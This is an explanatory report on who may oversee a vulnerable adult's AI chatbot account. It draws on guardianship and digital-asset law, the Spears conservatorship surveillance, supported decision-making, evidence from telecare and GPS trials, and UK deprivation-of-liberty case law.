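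This act treats the content of messages differently from a catalogue of them. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Massachusetts Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2023), a bill based on the model, defines the catalogue as the people a user has communicated with, their electronic addresses, and the time and date of each message. In the state version reproduced in PocketLaw's *Disclosure of digital assets to conservator or guardian of protected person*, a court may grant a guardian access after an opportunity for a hearing. By default, the company gives the guardian the catalogue and other digital records, but not the content. The document appointing an attorney must grant access to content for the attorney to receive it. Triage Cancer's *Estate Planning State Laws* describes the same limit on private messages in Florida and the District of Columbia.

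Under the Utah Code's *Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act*, users can also allow or forbid disclosure themselves, either through a tool the company provides or, if they haven't used one, in a document such as a power of attorney. Either instruction overrides a contrary clause that the user accepted only as part of the terms of service as a whole.

Conversations with a chatbot don't fit these rules well. A catalogue lists the people someone has written to, but Ruth's chats involve no other person. A guardian might argue that a transcript is only a stored record, like a photograph, and that the default rule therefore entitles him to all of it. Ruth's lawyer would answer that she sent messages and received replies, so the transcript is the content of communications. The lawyer has the better argument, since people tell chatbots the kinds of things they would write in a private letter.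 A company could avoid most of the dispute by asking users in advance who, if anyone, may read their chats if they lose capacity.

### How many adults have a guardian

Nobody knows how many American adults are under guardianship. The usual figure is 1.3 million, or about one adult in 200. The National Center on Elder Abuse traces it to a 2016 estimate of open cases by the National Center for State Courts, which had estimated 1.5 million in 2011. The drop doesn't show that guardianship became rarer, because the earlier figure was a "best guess" based on data from four states and left out conservatorships, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Limitations of "official" statistics*.

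Lawmakers still rely on this estimate, which is now ten years old. The U.S. Senate's *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in March, puts the number at 1.3 million or more. It also states that most guardianships are full and that people very rarely get their rights back. If so, courts are doing the opposite of what the model act's comment recommends. But these are the findings of a reform bill, and most of the records needed to check them don't exist.

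The Legal Services Corporation's *Understanding Adult Guardianship Through Civil Court Data* (2025) compares states by the number of cases filed per 10,000 adults, which measures new cases, not how many people remain under guardianship. Most courts can't report how many adults have guardians, who the guardians are or how long cases last, according to another Legal Services Corporation brief. Justice in Aging, an advocacy group, adds that nobody has national data on the adults' ages or on the health problems that led to guardianship. Without that data, nobody can tell how many are more like Colin and how many are more like Ruth.

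Brenda Uekert of the National Center for State Courts estimated that courts oversee at least $50 billion in adult conservatorships, Business Insider reports. The same article describes a 2016 federal inquiry that asked court officials in six states about abuse, and none of the six consistently tracked cases of elder abuse by guardians.

### Lawful authority and a copied phone

In 2008 a Los Angeles court made James Spears the conservator of his daughter, the singer Britney Spears, after ambulances twice took her to hospital for involuntary psychiatric evaluation. In September 2021 the *New York Times* published an investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, into how he and Black Box, the security firm he hired, had watched her. The main source was Alex Vlasov, who had worked at the firm for nine years and supplied emails, text messages and audio recordings.

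Vlasov recalled that when Spears wanted an iPhone, Edan Yemini, the head of the firm, asked him how to monitor one. When Vlasov asked what he meant, Yemini answered, "Parental controls," according to Today. They used a cruder method, in which someone connected an iPad to her iCloud account so that it also showed her texts, FaceTime calls, notes, photographs and browsing history. Screenshots obtained by the newspaper indicated that her father monitored her conversations with her mother, her boyfriend, her friends and her court-appointed lawyer.

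Vlasov also kept a copy of more than 180 hours of audio from a device hidden in her bedroom, and the *Times* reviewed the recordings to confirm they were authentic. James Spears's lawyer responded that his client had stayed within his authority, and that his daughter, her lawyer or the court had known and consented. The *Times* couldn't establish whether the court had known. According to BuzzFeed News, a former FBI agent hired by the singer's side later corroborated the surveillance allegations, while a lawyer for James Spears told the court that his client "did nothing wrong". The conservatorship ended in November 2021.

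Spears had several of the protections that guardianship law relies on, including a judge, a lawyer and visits from a court investigator. These people could help her only if she could speak to them privately. Some of the bedroom recordings date from around the time of an investigator's visit in September 2016. In 2019, while she was in a treatment facility, she tried to hire a new lawyer, and Vlasov's material showed that her father and others were tracking the attempt. The next year her lawyer asked in writing for confirmation that nobody else could read what was on her new phone. A lawyer for James Spears answered that he had no access to her calls, voicemail or texts.

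The model act's limits on contact might not have stopped this, because reading someone's messages isn't the same as restricting them. But monitoring can have much the same effect. A woman who expects to be questioned about her messages will choose her words carefully. In BuzzFeed News' *Britney Spears’ Phone And Private Conversations Were Allegedly Under Strict Surveillance*, Vlasov describes Spears's father confronting her about why she hadn't texted a particular person.

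The rules on digital accounts wouldn't have helped much in practice either. They govern requests to a company, and whoever set up the iPad used her own account, so she didn't need to ask Apple. The Kansas draft is better on this point because it bars a guardian from accessing an adult's digital assets by any method without a court's authority.

A case with round-the-clock guards and a fortune of nearly $60 million is hard to generalise from, and much of the evidence comes from one former employee. But copying the account took no special equipment, and any relative who knows the password to a chatbot account can do the same. A company can make this harder by showing the user every signed-in device and by giving overseers a separate login, so that their visits appear in the account's history.

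It should also hide some conversations from every overseer. If Ruth asks a chatbot how to get a new guardian, her current guardian shouldn't receive the transcript, or even a topic heading such as "Legal advice", which would reveal nearly as much.

### Article 12 and the case against guardians

Some disability advocates think reducing the use of guardianship matters more than supervising guardians better. The National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship* describes guardianship as removing rights protected by the US Constitution. In testimony to the Senate, Zoe Brennan-Krohn called for far fewer people to be under guardianship and for many kinds of support that don't involve a court. The best-developed alternative is supported decision-making, in which a person keeps the legal right to decide and chooses supporters to help.

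Supported decision-making gets much of its legal backing from the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life", and governments must give them access to the support they may need to use it. Any measure that affects legal capacity must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, be free of undue influence, last for the shortest time possible and be subject to regular independent review.

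Article 12 doesn't mention guardianship, and governments disagree about whether it rules guardianship out. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee of experts that monitors the convention argued that a lack of mental capacity (decision-making skills) never justifies taking away legal capacity (the standing to hold rights and act on them). It therefore rejected tests like the one in England's Mental Capacity Act and called on governments to replace substitute decision-making, including guardianship, with support. If nobody can establish what a person wants after significant efforts, the committee would have others act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

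Several governments don't accept this. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that it read Article 12 as allowing substitute decisions as a last resort, with safeguards. Canada made a similar declaration and reserved the right to keep such arrangements. General comments are influential, but they don't bind governments as the treaty does. The treaty doesn't bind the United States, which hasn't ratified it, as Kohn (2021) notes in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*.

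The strongest practical objection concerns people who can't express any will, even with help. If Ruth reaches the last stage of dementia, somebody will have to decide about her medicine, and calling that person a supporter could hide the fact that they are making the decision. The committee's standard does require that person to ask what Ruth would want rather than what is good for her, but American guardians under the model act already have to begin with nearly the same question. The disagreement is therefore narrower than either side's rhetoric implies. The difference is that the model act, unlike the committee, allows someone to overrule a choice that is clearly Ruth's when her impairment leads her into serious harm.

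### How an agreement works

British Columbia passed the first Canadian law of this kind in 1996, and Texas passed the first American statute in 2015, according to the *SDM Resource Library* of the Center for Public Representation, a disability-rights law centre. By late 2024, eighteen states and the District of Columbia had statutes specifically on supported decision-making. The Center records another in Utah in 2025, which makes at least nineteen states. Counts vary because some laws only mention the practice. Wyoming's, for instance, covers support only in connection with organ transplants.

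Connecticut nearly authorized supporter agreements in 2026, but the legislature instead passed an act that sets up a working group to study the idea, including how to protect people from a supporter's conflicts of interest. A bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes the proposed agreements, whose terms were fairly typical. An agreement had to be written and dated, and had to describe the kinds of decision it covered. The decision-maker had to enter it voluntarily, understand what it did, and sign it with at least one supporter and two adult witnesses. The supporter could then help her understand information, options and responsibilities.

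A supporter has no power to make decisions for the individual, according to *The Roles of Guardians, Supporters, and Advocates* (2026), a chart that compares these roles. Colorado's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also allows an adult without a guardian or conservator to make any decision without consulting her supporters, even after signing an agreement.

Under Texas law, a supporter can help the person obtain records relevant to a decision that the agreement covers, and must keep them confidential. Anyone who receives a copy of the agreement must rely on it and is protected from liability for doing so in good faith. A recipient who has reason to think the supporter is abusing or exploiting the person must report it.

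Suppose Colin names his sister as his supporter for money and online messages. He forwards her a message from the woman who wants $400, and she tells him why she thinks the woman is a fraud. If he understands that and still wants to pay, he can. His sister may find this maddening. She can argue with him, but the agreement gives her no power to block the payment.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0663* describes its agreements as being for adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities who have the capacity to make decisions with proper support, so some vulnerable adults don't qualify. Ruth would probably fall outside that description even when she is lucid, because her dementia began late in life.

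### Whether support turns into control

In 2013 the legal scholars Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell published an influential critique, *Supported Decision-Making: A Viable Alternative to Guardianship?* They sympathized with the aim of supported decision-making but objected that governments were promoting it with almost no evidence of how supporters and disabled people reach decisions together, or whether those decisions are any better. They also worried that a supporter could steer someone's choice while the law still treated it as that person's own.

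The way the agreements work makes the second worry especially serious. A supporter is often someone the person depends on for meals, transport or company, and can choose which facts to explain and in what tone. If Colin's sister wants him to give up his flat, she can describe the rent at length and leave out that he could apply for help with it. A guardian who did the same would at least have to defend the decision as his own. Colorado's agreements create no fiduciary relationship, so the agreement alone doesn't give Colin a claim that his sister broke a duty of loyalty.

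Defenders reply that families already exert undue influence on disabled relatives without an agreement, and that a written one at least names who is doing it. They add that guardianship doesn't remove the danger either, as the allegations in the Spears case show, and gives a bad overseer much more power. Both points are fair, but they show only that an agreement may be better than guardianship or nothing, not that it protects people well.

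Lawmakers have tried to add protections. In Arizona, a witness or notary must affirm that the person appeared to be of sound mind and free from duress when signing, according to the National Notary Association. The amended purpose clause in Illinois now refers to protecting vulnerable adults from exploitation. Another proposal there, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5365*, would have supporters and the person review each agreement every two years. The review probably protects the person more than the witnessed signing does, since a supporter may treat them less kindly a year later.

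Evidence on results has grown only slightly since 2013. The Center for Public Representation and Nonotuck, a service provider in western Massachusetts, ran an early pilot with nine adults who had intellectual or developmental disabilities. Evaluators from the Human Services Research Institute interviewed the participants and their supporters over two years and reported that the participants' choices were respected, that many felt prouder and more confident, and that no abuse or exploitation had resulted from the arrangement.

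That is encouraging, but the group had only nine people. If one such arrangement in five led to exploitation, a group that size would still contain no cases about 13% of the time. The participants also had committed supporters and professionals observing them, which most families don't have. Christine Bigby and colleagues reviewed Australian pilots from 2010 to 2015 and found that these were also small and that participants mostly spoke well of them. The pilots also had trouble finding supporters for isolated people, who may need help most.

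Researchers don't appear to have run a randomised trial comparing supported decision-making agreements with guardianship, and it would be hard to justify assigning people to lose their rights. Better records would be easier to get, but the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Annual Report on Supported Decision-Making Agreements* (2025) still repeated a 2022 recommendation to look for other sources of data. Kohn and her co-authors are right that the outcomes are largely unknown. The case for support rests mainly on the person's right to decide, which doesn't depend on making good decisions.

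### What each overseer should get in an AI account

No statute sets out what these three kinds of overseer may do in a chatbot account. The following division is a proposal that follows from their different legal positions:

| | Guardian or conservator | Attorney | Supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Only if a court order specifically covers them | Only if the document expressly grants access to content | Only what the adult chooses to share |
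| Payments and subscriptions | If the order covers money | Within the financial power | Can explain them, but not change them |
| Limits on features or hours | Those the order authorises, with a date for review | None that the adult has capacity to refuse | Those the adult has agreed to and can switch off |
| What ends the access | A court order, or the end of the guardianship | Revocation, or a court order | Either person's decision |

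OpenAI's parental link, which the teenager can end at any time, resembles the last column more than the first. It would need one change to suit Colin and his sister, which is to let him turn off a single limit without dismissing her.

A guardian needs access that doesn't depend on Ruth accepting or keeping a link, but guardianship shouldn't automatically turn on every control. A guardian with power only over Ruth's medical care has no more claim to her late-night chats than her doctor does.

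### Checking that the authority is real

Companies already ask for documents in related cases. Under the digital-assets laws, a guardian who wants records normally has to send a written request and a certified copy of the court order. The company needs the full order because limits on the guardian's powers may appear after the first page. Someone at the company has to read it and open only the settings that match the powers it grants.

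It is harder for a company to find out whether the order is still in force. Most American courts can't report who the guardians in their area are, so there is no national register to search. In the Kansas draft, letters of guardianship and orders that remove a guardian are public records unless a court seals them, so a company can at least check one case at a time. It could also ask for a fresh copy every year and close the overseer's access if none arrives.

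Powers of attorney are easier to check in some countries than in others. In England and Wales, the Office of the Public Guardian registers lasting powers of attorney and, for many of them, issues the people involved a code that lets a bank or other organisation view a summary online. An AI company could use the same kind of code. Many American powers of attorney are kept privately until somebody needs them, and a forged or revoked one can look like a valid one. A company might therefore ask Ruth directly, in plain words, whether she knows that her son has asked for access. Her answer wouldn't settle whether the document is valid, but an alarmed "no" would be a good reason to pause and investigate.

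For a supporter, the user's current wishes matter more than a document. An agreement that Colin signed three years ago doesn't show that he still trusts his sister today. The company should ask him whether he still wants her as his supporter when she isn't signed in, and ask again after a few months. She could still be standing behind him when he answers, so he also needs a way to withdraw later that doesn't alert her at that moment. A notice like the one OpenAI sends to parents when a teen unlinks would discourage an adult with a bullying supporter from unlinking.

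If the papers are unclear or two relatives send conflicting ones, the company should withhold the user's conversations until a court or the user settles the matter. Showing them to the wrong person can't be undone, whereas the company can lift a mistaken time limit the next day.

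## Watching adults: evidence from elder and disability care

Even if a court authorises Ruth's son to watch her, watching may not keep her safer. Researchers don't appear to have run a large trial of chatbot monitoring for vulnerable adults. But care services have used alarms, sensors, trackers and cameras with older and disabled people for decades, and researchers have tested some of this equipment in large randomised trials.

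### Alarms and sensors at home

Telecare is equipment that lets someone at a distance respond to trouble in a person's home. The simplest form is a pendant with a button, which about 1.5 million people in the UK were using by 2013. The wearer decides when to press it. Newer devices, such as bed sensors, fall detectors and front-door sensors, automatically send information to a monitoring centre, and a carer gets a call when something differs from the usual pattern.

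The Department of Health set up a large trial of automatic monitoring, the Whole Systems Demonstrator, in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) covers 2,600 people with social care needs, whose average age was 75. The researchers randomised by doctor's practice, so all participants at the same practice either got telecare or continued with their usual care. Each person in the telecare group received a base unit, a pendant and about four other devices.

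Over the next year, 46.8% of the telecare group went into hospital, against 49.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths and weeks of home care were about the same in both groups. The trial provides less evidence about care home admissions, because only about 3% of each group moved into a care home.

A later English trial, ATTILA, recruited people who were much more likely to need a care home. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) reports that the trial enrolled 495 people with dementia, or with cognitive difficulties that suggested it, between 2013 and 2016. Their average age was 81. Everyone had an assessment of which devices they needed. Half were supposed to get all of those devices, while the other half got at most a pendant alarm and detectors for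 smoke and carbon monoxide.

The full package did not keep people at home significantly longer. People who had it entered care at 0.84 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for their slightly milder impairment at the start. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.12, so the true effect could be anything from a worthwhile delay to a slightly earlier move. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall of about 30% in admissions, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

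People with the full package also rated their own health lower, a difference equivalent to about five weeks of full health per person over two years. Howard and colleagues advise caution because many of these ratings were missing by the end and carers' ratings showed no such gap. But nothing in the trial suggests that the extra equipment improved people's lives overall.

The reasons people moved into care, and the serious incidents they had, differed between the groups:

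| | Full package (248 people) | Basic devices (247 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved into care because they couldn't manage everyday activities | 14 | 29 |
| Moved into care because of wandering | 5 | 13 |
| Moved into care because of safety concerns | 12 | 4 |
| Had a serious incident related to behaviour | 5 | 16 |
| Had a serious incident related to safety concerns | 13 | 5 |

The equipment may have helped a few people who wandered. It may also have made families more aware of dangers at home, which Howard and colleagues suggest may explain the extra moves made for safety reasons. A daughter who learns that her father left the front door open four times in a month may decide that he can't live alone, even if he had been doing it for years. These numbers are small, and when researchers compare this many categories, some gaps will appear by chance. The explanation is still plausible, and it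 would apply to chatbots. If Ruth's son got a weekly list of her topics, he might see "memory loss" every week and start looking for a care home, although nothing about her had changed.

People in the comparison groups of both trials could have a pendant alarm, so the trials compared more watching with less. Howard and colleagues suggest that such basic devices may prevent a good deal of harm on their own. If so, much of the benefit may come from a button that the person presses herself, and sensors that report on her automatically may add little. The closest equivalent in a chatbot would be an easy way for Ruth to ask someone she trusts for help.

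The trials tested the equipment available at the time, and services didn't always use it well. In ATTILA, staff often recommended devices that didn't match the person's assessed needs. They installed 888 devices in the full-package group, including 338 for safety and 160 reminders, but only 12 for communication and 4 for leisure. Yet staying in touch with people was one of the four things caregivers in Piper's focus groups were trying to help with. Newer equipment, properly matched to the person, might do better. But English councils were delivering telecare in much the same way, so the results are a fair guide to what families were getting.

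### Tracking people who get lost

Dementia often damages a person's sense of direction. *Effectiveness of interventions for preventing people with dementia exiting or getting lost* (Emrich-Mills, Puthusseryppady and Hornberger) cites estimates that between 30% and 70% of people with dementia get lost at least once. This can happen on a routine errand with little warning, and in extreme cases the person is injured or dies.

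The evidence for using GPS trackers in dementia care is poor. Emrich-Mills and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of ways to stop people with dementia from leaving unsupervised or getting lost, including trackers, alarms and training for carers. The studies had 814 participants in total, and a typical study had about 20. The reviewers judged 17 of the studies so open to bias that they provided no useful evidence, and found serious risks of bias in the other eight. They could not recommend any of the methods.

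The most common design measured the same people before and after the intervention, with no comparison group. This design is especially unreliable for testing trackers. Families tend to buy one after a frightening month, and the next month would often have been calmer anyway. They may also start locking the door or going along on walks at the same time. And because dementia progresses, someone who goes missing less often a year later may have become too frail to walk far. Only two of the 25 studies measured getting lost directly. Most counted things like attempts to leave a building.

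*Mobile Safety Alarms Based on GPS Technology* (Ehn, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) covered only GPS alarms for people over 50 and included 16 studies, one of them a randomised trial. People generally found the devices acceptable, but there was no clear evidence that they worked. The research also fell short of what Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence expects for technology that tracks a patient's location.

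Even the findings on acceptability should be read with some caution, because so many participants dropped out. A Swedish study recruited 76 people with dementia and had 20 in its final sample. A German study began with 12 participants and ended with 4. Illness probably forced some of them to stop, but people who disliked the device had an extra reason to leave, and their opinions are missing from the results.

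Newer studies have not filled the gap. *GPS devices can help caregivers of dementia patients* (Shryock, 2025) describes a Texas study of 41 pairs of caregivers and patients, in which 70% of the caregivers said the device was in use every day. This shows that families will use a tracker, but not that fewer people come to harm. *Implementing global positioning system trackers for people with dementia* (2024) suggests that trackers could delay a move into round-the-clock care, and calls for larger and more diverse studies before health services adopt them routinely.

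A tracker also helps only when somebody acts on it. According to Horwitz's report, Wongbandue's family could follow his AirTag on the night he set out for New York, but he fell before anyone reached him.

### What caregivers gain

The studies of trackers are weak, but that doesn't show that trackers fail, and caregivers have good reasons for wanting them. Beynon, Hirani and colleagues (2012), in *The impact on carers of individuals with social care needs*, list carers' worries: leaving the person alone, the risk of harm, and an emergency at home while they are out. A wife who can't go to the shops without wondering whether her husband has walked onto a main road is under strain every day.

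The alternative to GPS tracking is often worse for the person with dementia. *State-of-the-Art Sensors for Remote Care of People with Dementia during a Pandemic* describes a study in which carers said that without GPS they would have had to consider restricting their relative's movements. The people with dementia valued the freedom to go out and said they didn't feel tracked. The reviewers suggest this was probably because the carers checked the location only when they needed to.

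A tracker may be the least restrictive alternative for someone whose family would otherwise lock the door, but families don't always replace the lock with the tracker. Most caregivers in one study covered by *Telecaregiving for Dementia* preferred to use GPS as a backup to locked doors or supervision. A company that justifies a control as the gentler option should check whether families who turn it on stop using the harsher one.

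Families report reassurance more consistently than any other benefit, but it is harder to find in measurements. Three of the ten tracking studies in the same review used validated scales for outcomes such as caregivers' stress and quality of life, and none found a significant effect. In one of the three, caregivers thought they spent less time searching, but nobody checked this by observation. Reassurance still matters because an exhausted caregiver may be unable to continue, and repeated incidents of getting lost make a family more likely to turn to a care home. However, the person with the tracker gives up privacy for relief that goes mostly to the caregiver.

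The design of a tracking device affects how much privacy the wearer loses. In interviews reported in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, researchers described two versions of a GPS bracelet to people with dementia and family caregivers. One sends the wearer's location all the time, and the other sends a signal only when the wearer leaves a set area. Interviewees hoped the bracelets would give the wearer more independence and safety, but they also feared being patronised and losing privacy. The second version seems to keep most of the protection, since keeping a man safe doesn't require a record of which friends he visited inside the agreed area.

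### Cameras in nursing-home rooms

Families who put a camera in a nursing-home room are usually watching the staff. Steve Piskor hid one in his mother Esther's room in Cleveland, Ohio, and recorded aides mistreating her. Ohio later passed Esther's Law, which lets residents and their families install cameras. A woman with dementia may be unable to report that someone hit her, or nobody may believe her, so a recording can be the only usable evidence.

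A camera in a resident's room also films her while aides wash and dress her. For *Cameras on Beds* (2019), Clara Berridge, Jodi Halpern and Karen Levy surveyed staff in American nursing homes and assisted-living facilities. The staff's main concerns included privacy and dignity. They also worried about how constant filming affects trust between them and families. An aide who expects a complaint about every clumsy moment may become more careful or spend less time in the room.

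At least a dozen states now have laws on cameras in residents' rooms. The exact count depends on whether it includes states that rely on regulations or official guidelines. The laws typically require written consent from the resident, or from a representative if she can't decide, and from any roommate. Many also require a sign at the door. The consent rule is weakest for residents who can't decide for themselves, and these are the residents for whom a camera is most likely to be useful. A daughter who wants the camera and is also her mother's representative may in effect be consenting to her own request.

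Parental controls are designed for accounts that belong to one person, such as a teenager's, so they don't address the privacy of roommates. A voice assistant on a shared bedside table picks up speech from both residents. Even a private chat can include details about other people, such as the neighbour whose divorce Ruth describes or the nephew she can't stand, and nobody asked them whether her son may read about them.

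### Why parents and children disagree

Berridge and Terrie Fox Wetle interviewed older people and their adult children about location tracking, home sensors and web cameras. *Why Older Adults and Their Children Disagree About In-Home Surveillance Technology, Sensors, and Tracking* (2020) reports that the children liked each technology better than their parents did. The children tended to underestimate how well their parents could understand the technology and how much it mattered to involve them in the decision. They were confident they could persuade their parents to use it.

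This finding is awkward for any product that asks the older person to accept an invitation. If Ruth depends on her son for lifts to the doctor, her acceptance is weak evidence that she wants him to see anything. A company would learn more by asking her separately, before he makes his request, what she would be happy for him to know.

Researchers are now looking for kinds of information that both sides can accept. *A Glimpse, Not a Gaze* (Li, Katsuragawa and Wallace, 2026) proposes replacing video with a simple AI-generated sketch of what the person is doing. The planned study pairs people aged 65 or over who live independently with one of their adult children. For ten days, both will receive three or four short surveys a day about their activity, mood and availability. Each answer will bring up a matching sketch, and the participant will say whether they would share it with the other person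 and whether they would want to receive one like it. In interviews afterwards, participants will sort the sketches into groups such as "Happy to Share" and "Never Share".

The study's design has been published, but its results have not. The study is unusual in treating parents and children alike, so a son may find that he doesn't want his mother to know when he is in bed at noon. But the participants report their own activities and judge sketches that the researchers made in advance, so the results will show what people say they would share, which may differ from what they accept once a real sensor is running. The participants also have to complete four surveys a day on a smartphone, so they are unlikely to have moderate dementia.

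*Navigating Privacy and Trust* (LaRubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) reviews what older people want from AI assistants. In one study, researchers showed older adults storyboards in which an assistant passed information to family or carers. The participants wanted the assistant to protect their independence for as long as possible and to share more if their health declined. In another study, older people wanted the assistant to share sensitive information only with those who need it. A setting that Ruth could choose in advance would fit both preferences much better than a switch that shows her son everything from the first day.

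### Electronic visit verification

Disabled people in the United States have lived with a different kind of monitoring, which governments introduced mainly to prevent fraud. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires states to electronically verify home care visits funded by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each record must show the type of service, who received and provided it, the date, the place, and the start and end times. The law doesn't require GPS, but many workers check in through a phone app that records their location.

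Alexandra Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification* (2021), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes how workers lost time and sometimes pay when the app failed or flagged an ordinary visit as irregular. Because an aide spends the day with the disabled person, the system in effect also records that person's location. Some disabled people felt pressure to stay at home, since a check-in from anywhere else could cause trouble for the aide.

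Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair wants to meet her aide at a café instead of at her flat. Nobody has forbidden it, but the woman may stop suggesting it if it could delay her aide's pay. Programmes that fund home care exist largely to let disabled people live in the community, and a system designed to check invoices can work against that purpose.

Mateescu's report rests on interviews and documents, so it doesn't show how common these problems are. Public programmes also do have to detect false claims. The report's main lesson for AI companies is that records described as protecting someone may instead serve whoever keeps them. A chatbot company might log a vulnerable adult's conversations to defend itself in a lawsuit and describe this as protection. The adult would lose privacy and have little reason to expect anyone to read the log in time to help.

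### A conversation that also measures decline

The UK Dementia Research Institute runs smart homes in which sensors monitor the daily lives of people with dementia. Staff have to respond to alerts, fix technical faults and telephone households, and this work is growing. Serban and Vaidyanathan (2026) describe an automated system that will handle some of the routine conversations and analyse participants' speech for signs of cognitive decline.

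Recruitment began in late August 2026, and data collection will run for at least six months. The researchers will measure whether people keep using the service, how easy they find it and how much work it saves. They expect that participants will find the service acceptable and that speech analysis may support decisions about care. They have not yet published any results from households.

Analysing speech makes more sense here than it would across all of a chatbot company's users. Staff already know the participants have dementia, so the software only has to detect change, which avoids most of the false flags that come from screening a healthy population. Staff can also compare a change in speech with the sensor data and phone the person.

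But the same call would serve two purposes, and a participant may see them very differently. A man might welcome a friendly voice asking whether his door sensor is working, but not want the call used to measure how long he takes to find a word. If he agreed to both in September and has forgotten the second purpose by December, his consent means less. It would help to remind him briefly at the start of each call, and to let him refuse the speech analysis but keep the calls.

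### What a chat log reveals

Sensors record what a person does, while a chat log can also reveal why. Suppose Ruth gets up at three in the morning and talks to her chatbot in the kitchen. Each device would give her son a different account of the same half hour:

| Device | What her son could learn |
|---|---|
| Motion sensor | Someone was in the kitchen from 3:05 to 3:35 |
| Door sensor | The front door stayed shut |
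| GPS tracker | She was at home |
| Camera | She sat at the table with her phone and looked upset |
| Chat log | She had forgotten her sister's name, is afraid that he will put her in a home, and asked how to change her will |

The motion sensor gives him a reason to ask how she slept, while the log shows him her fears, her opinion of him and her plans for her money, in which he may have a financial interest. The log also includes events from decades ago, which no device installed this year could have recorded.

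People tell chatbots about sensitive subjects partly because no relative is listening. According to research reviewed by LaRubbio and colleagues, older people see AI assistants as a place to ask about drug use, sex, isolation and dementia, which they may find hard to discuss with their doctors, families or friends. Chatbots also ask follow-up questions, so people may reveal more than they meant to.

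Some caregivers also turn to chatbots for emotional support. For *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs*, Spruill (2026) interviewed Heather Ruby, whose husband had cancer. Ruby preferred ChatGPT to group sessions or counselling, and asked it whether her anger was healthy. She said it got her through her emotions in the middle of the night. A motion sensor in her house would have recorded only that she was awake. She might never have asked about her anger if her husband's family had been able to read the chats.

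This is also why monitoring a chat changes it more than a motion sensor changes a walk to the kitchen. Ruth still has to go to the kitchen if she is thirsty, but she doesn't have to tell anyone that she is frightened. If she knows that her son reads the log, she may stop saying so in the chat. That would deprive him of the information he wanted and leave her with no one to talk to at three in the morning.

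However, a log can protect her in ways a motion sensor can't, such as by showing that a stranger asked her for $400. Her son has a good reason to know about that message, but he doesn't need the rest of the conversation to act on it.

### When supervision becomes a deprivation of liberty

European human rights law limits how far anyone can supervise an adult who lacks capacity. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects physical liberty. If a person's care amounts to a deprivation of liberty for which the state is responsible, the law must set out a procedure for authorising it, and the person must be able to challenge it in court.

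In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that an adult who lacked the capacity to decide about her living arrangements was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave, even if she was happy there. This definition is known as the acid test. The ruling led to a dramatic increase in applications to authorise deprivations of liberty, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026).

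On 2 June 2026, seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled the acid test. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code of practice under which people without capacity could still consent to their living arrangements by expressing their wishes and feelings, and the Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the court whether this was lawful. The justices agreed that it was. The *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) explains that the European court in Strasbourg had never used an acid test. That court looks at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, and compares difficult cases with imprisonment in a cell.

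The justices also separated consent from legal capacity. A person may be unable to weigh up different care homes but still know where she lives and be able to show whether she is happy there. Her acceptance can then count as valid consent, in which case she is not deprived of her liberty. If her feelings are in serious doubt, nobody may infer that she consents.

Suppose Ruth moves into a care home with a locked front door, sensors in her room and staff who always know where she is. She lacks the capacity to decide where to live. Under *Cheshire West*, the home needed an authorisation even if she was happy there. Now it probably needs one if she tries to open the front door every evening, but probably not if she settles in and says she likes the home.

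The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) lists supervision as a type of restriction, along with locked doors and sedating medication. It warns staff that compliance is not the same as consent, because fear of consequences, perceived pressure or a wish not to be a burden may keep a person from objecting. If a person seems content on some days and objects on others, staff should refer the case to the local authority or the Court of Protection.

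The new test is closer to what people mean by losing their liberty, and it gives weight to the wishes of adults whom the law previously treated as unable to consent. But it depends on staff reading those wishes correctly, and the staff work for the organisation that imposes the restrictions. The government expects far fewer authorisations in the long run, so fewer people will have an outside assessor look at their care. The International Bar Association's *Rule of law* reports that disability charities reacted with alarm. In a passage quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, the justices acknowledge that carers can overuse or abuse measures including electronic monitoring, even in a person's own home.

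Lower courts are still working out the consequences. By early November they had issued a growing number of judgments, most of which depend on the facts of the individual case, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026).

Reading someone's chats does not confine her, so it would not by itself deprive her of her liberty under either test. Ruth's contentment with her care home also doesn't mean that she agrees to staff reading her chats. Her protection would come mainly from Article 8 of the Convention, which covers private life. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) discusses a case about twin sisters whose care involved restrictions but, the judge found, did not deprive them of their liberty. He noted that Article 8, unlike Article 5, doesn't explicitly require a court to be involved. A lawyer argued that the council shouldn't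 be the only body assessing restrictions it imposes. The judge rejected the argument that someone independent of the state had to check them. He relied largely on the safeguards in the Care Act 2014, which include regular reviews of the care plan and an independent advocate for people who would struggle to take part.

Those safeguards can protect Ruth's conversations only if the reviewer and the advocate know that somebody is reading them, so her care plan should record who has access to her account and why. If she lives at home and the council has no part in her care, there is no plan to review, and her son could read her chats for years before anyone outside the family had a reason to ask.

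## Restricting and supporting an adult in conversation

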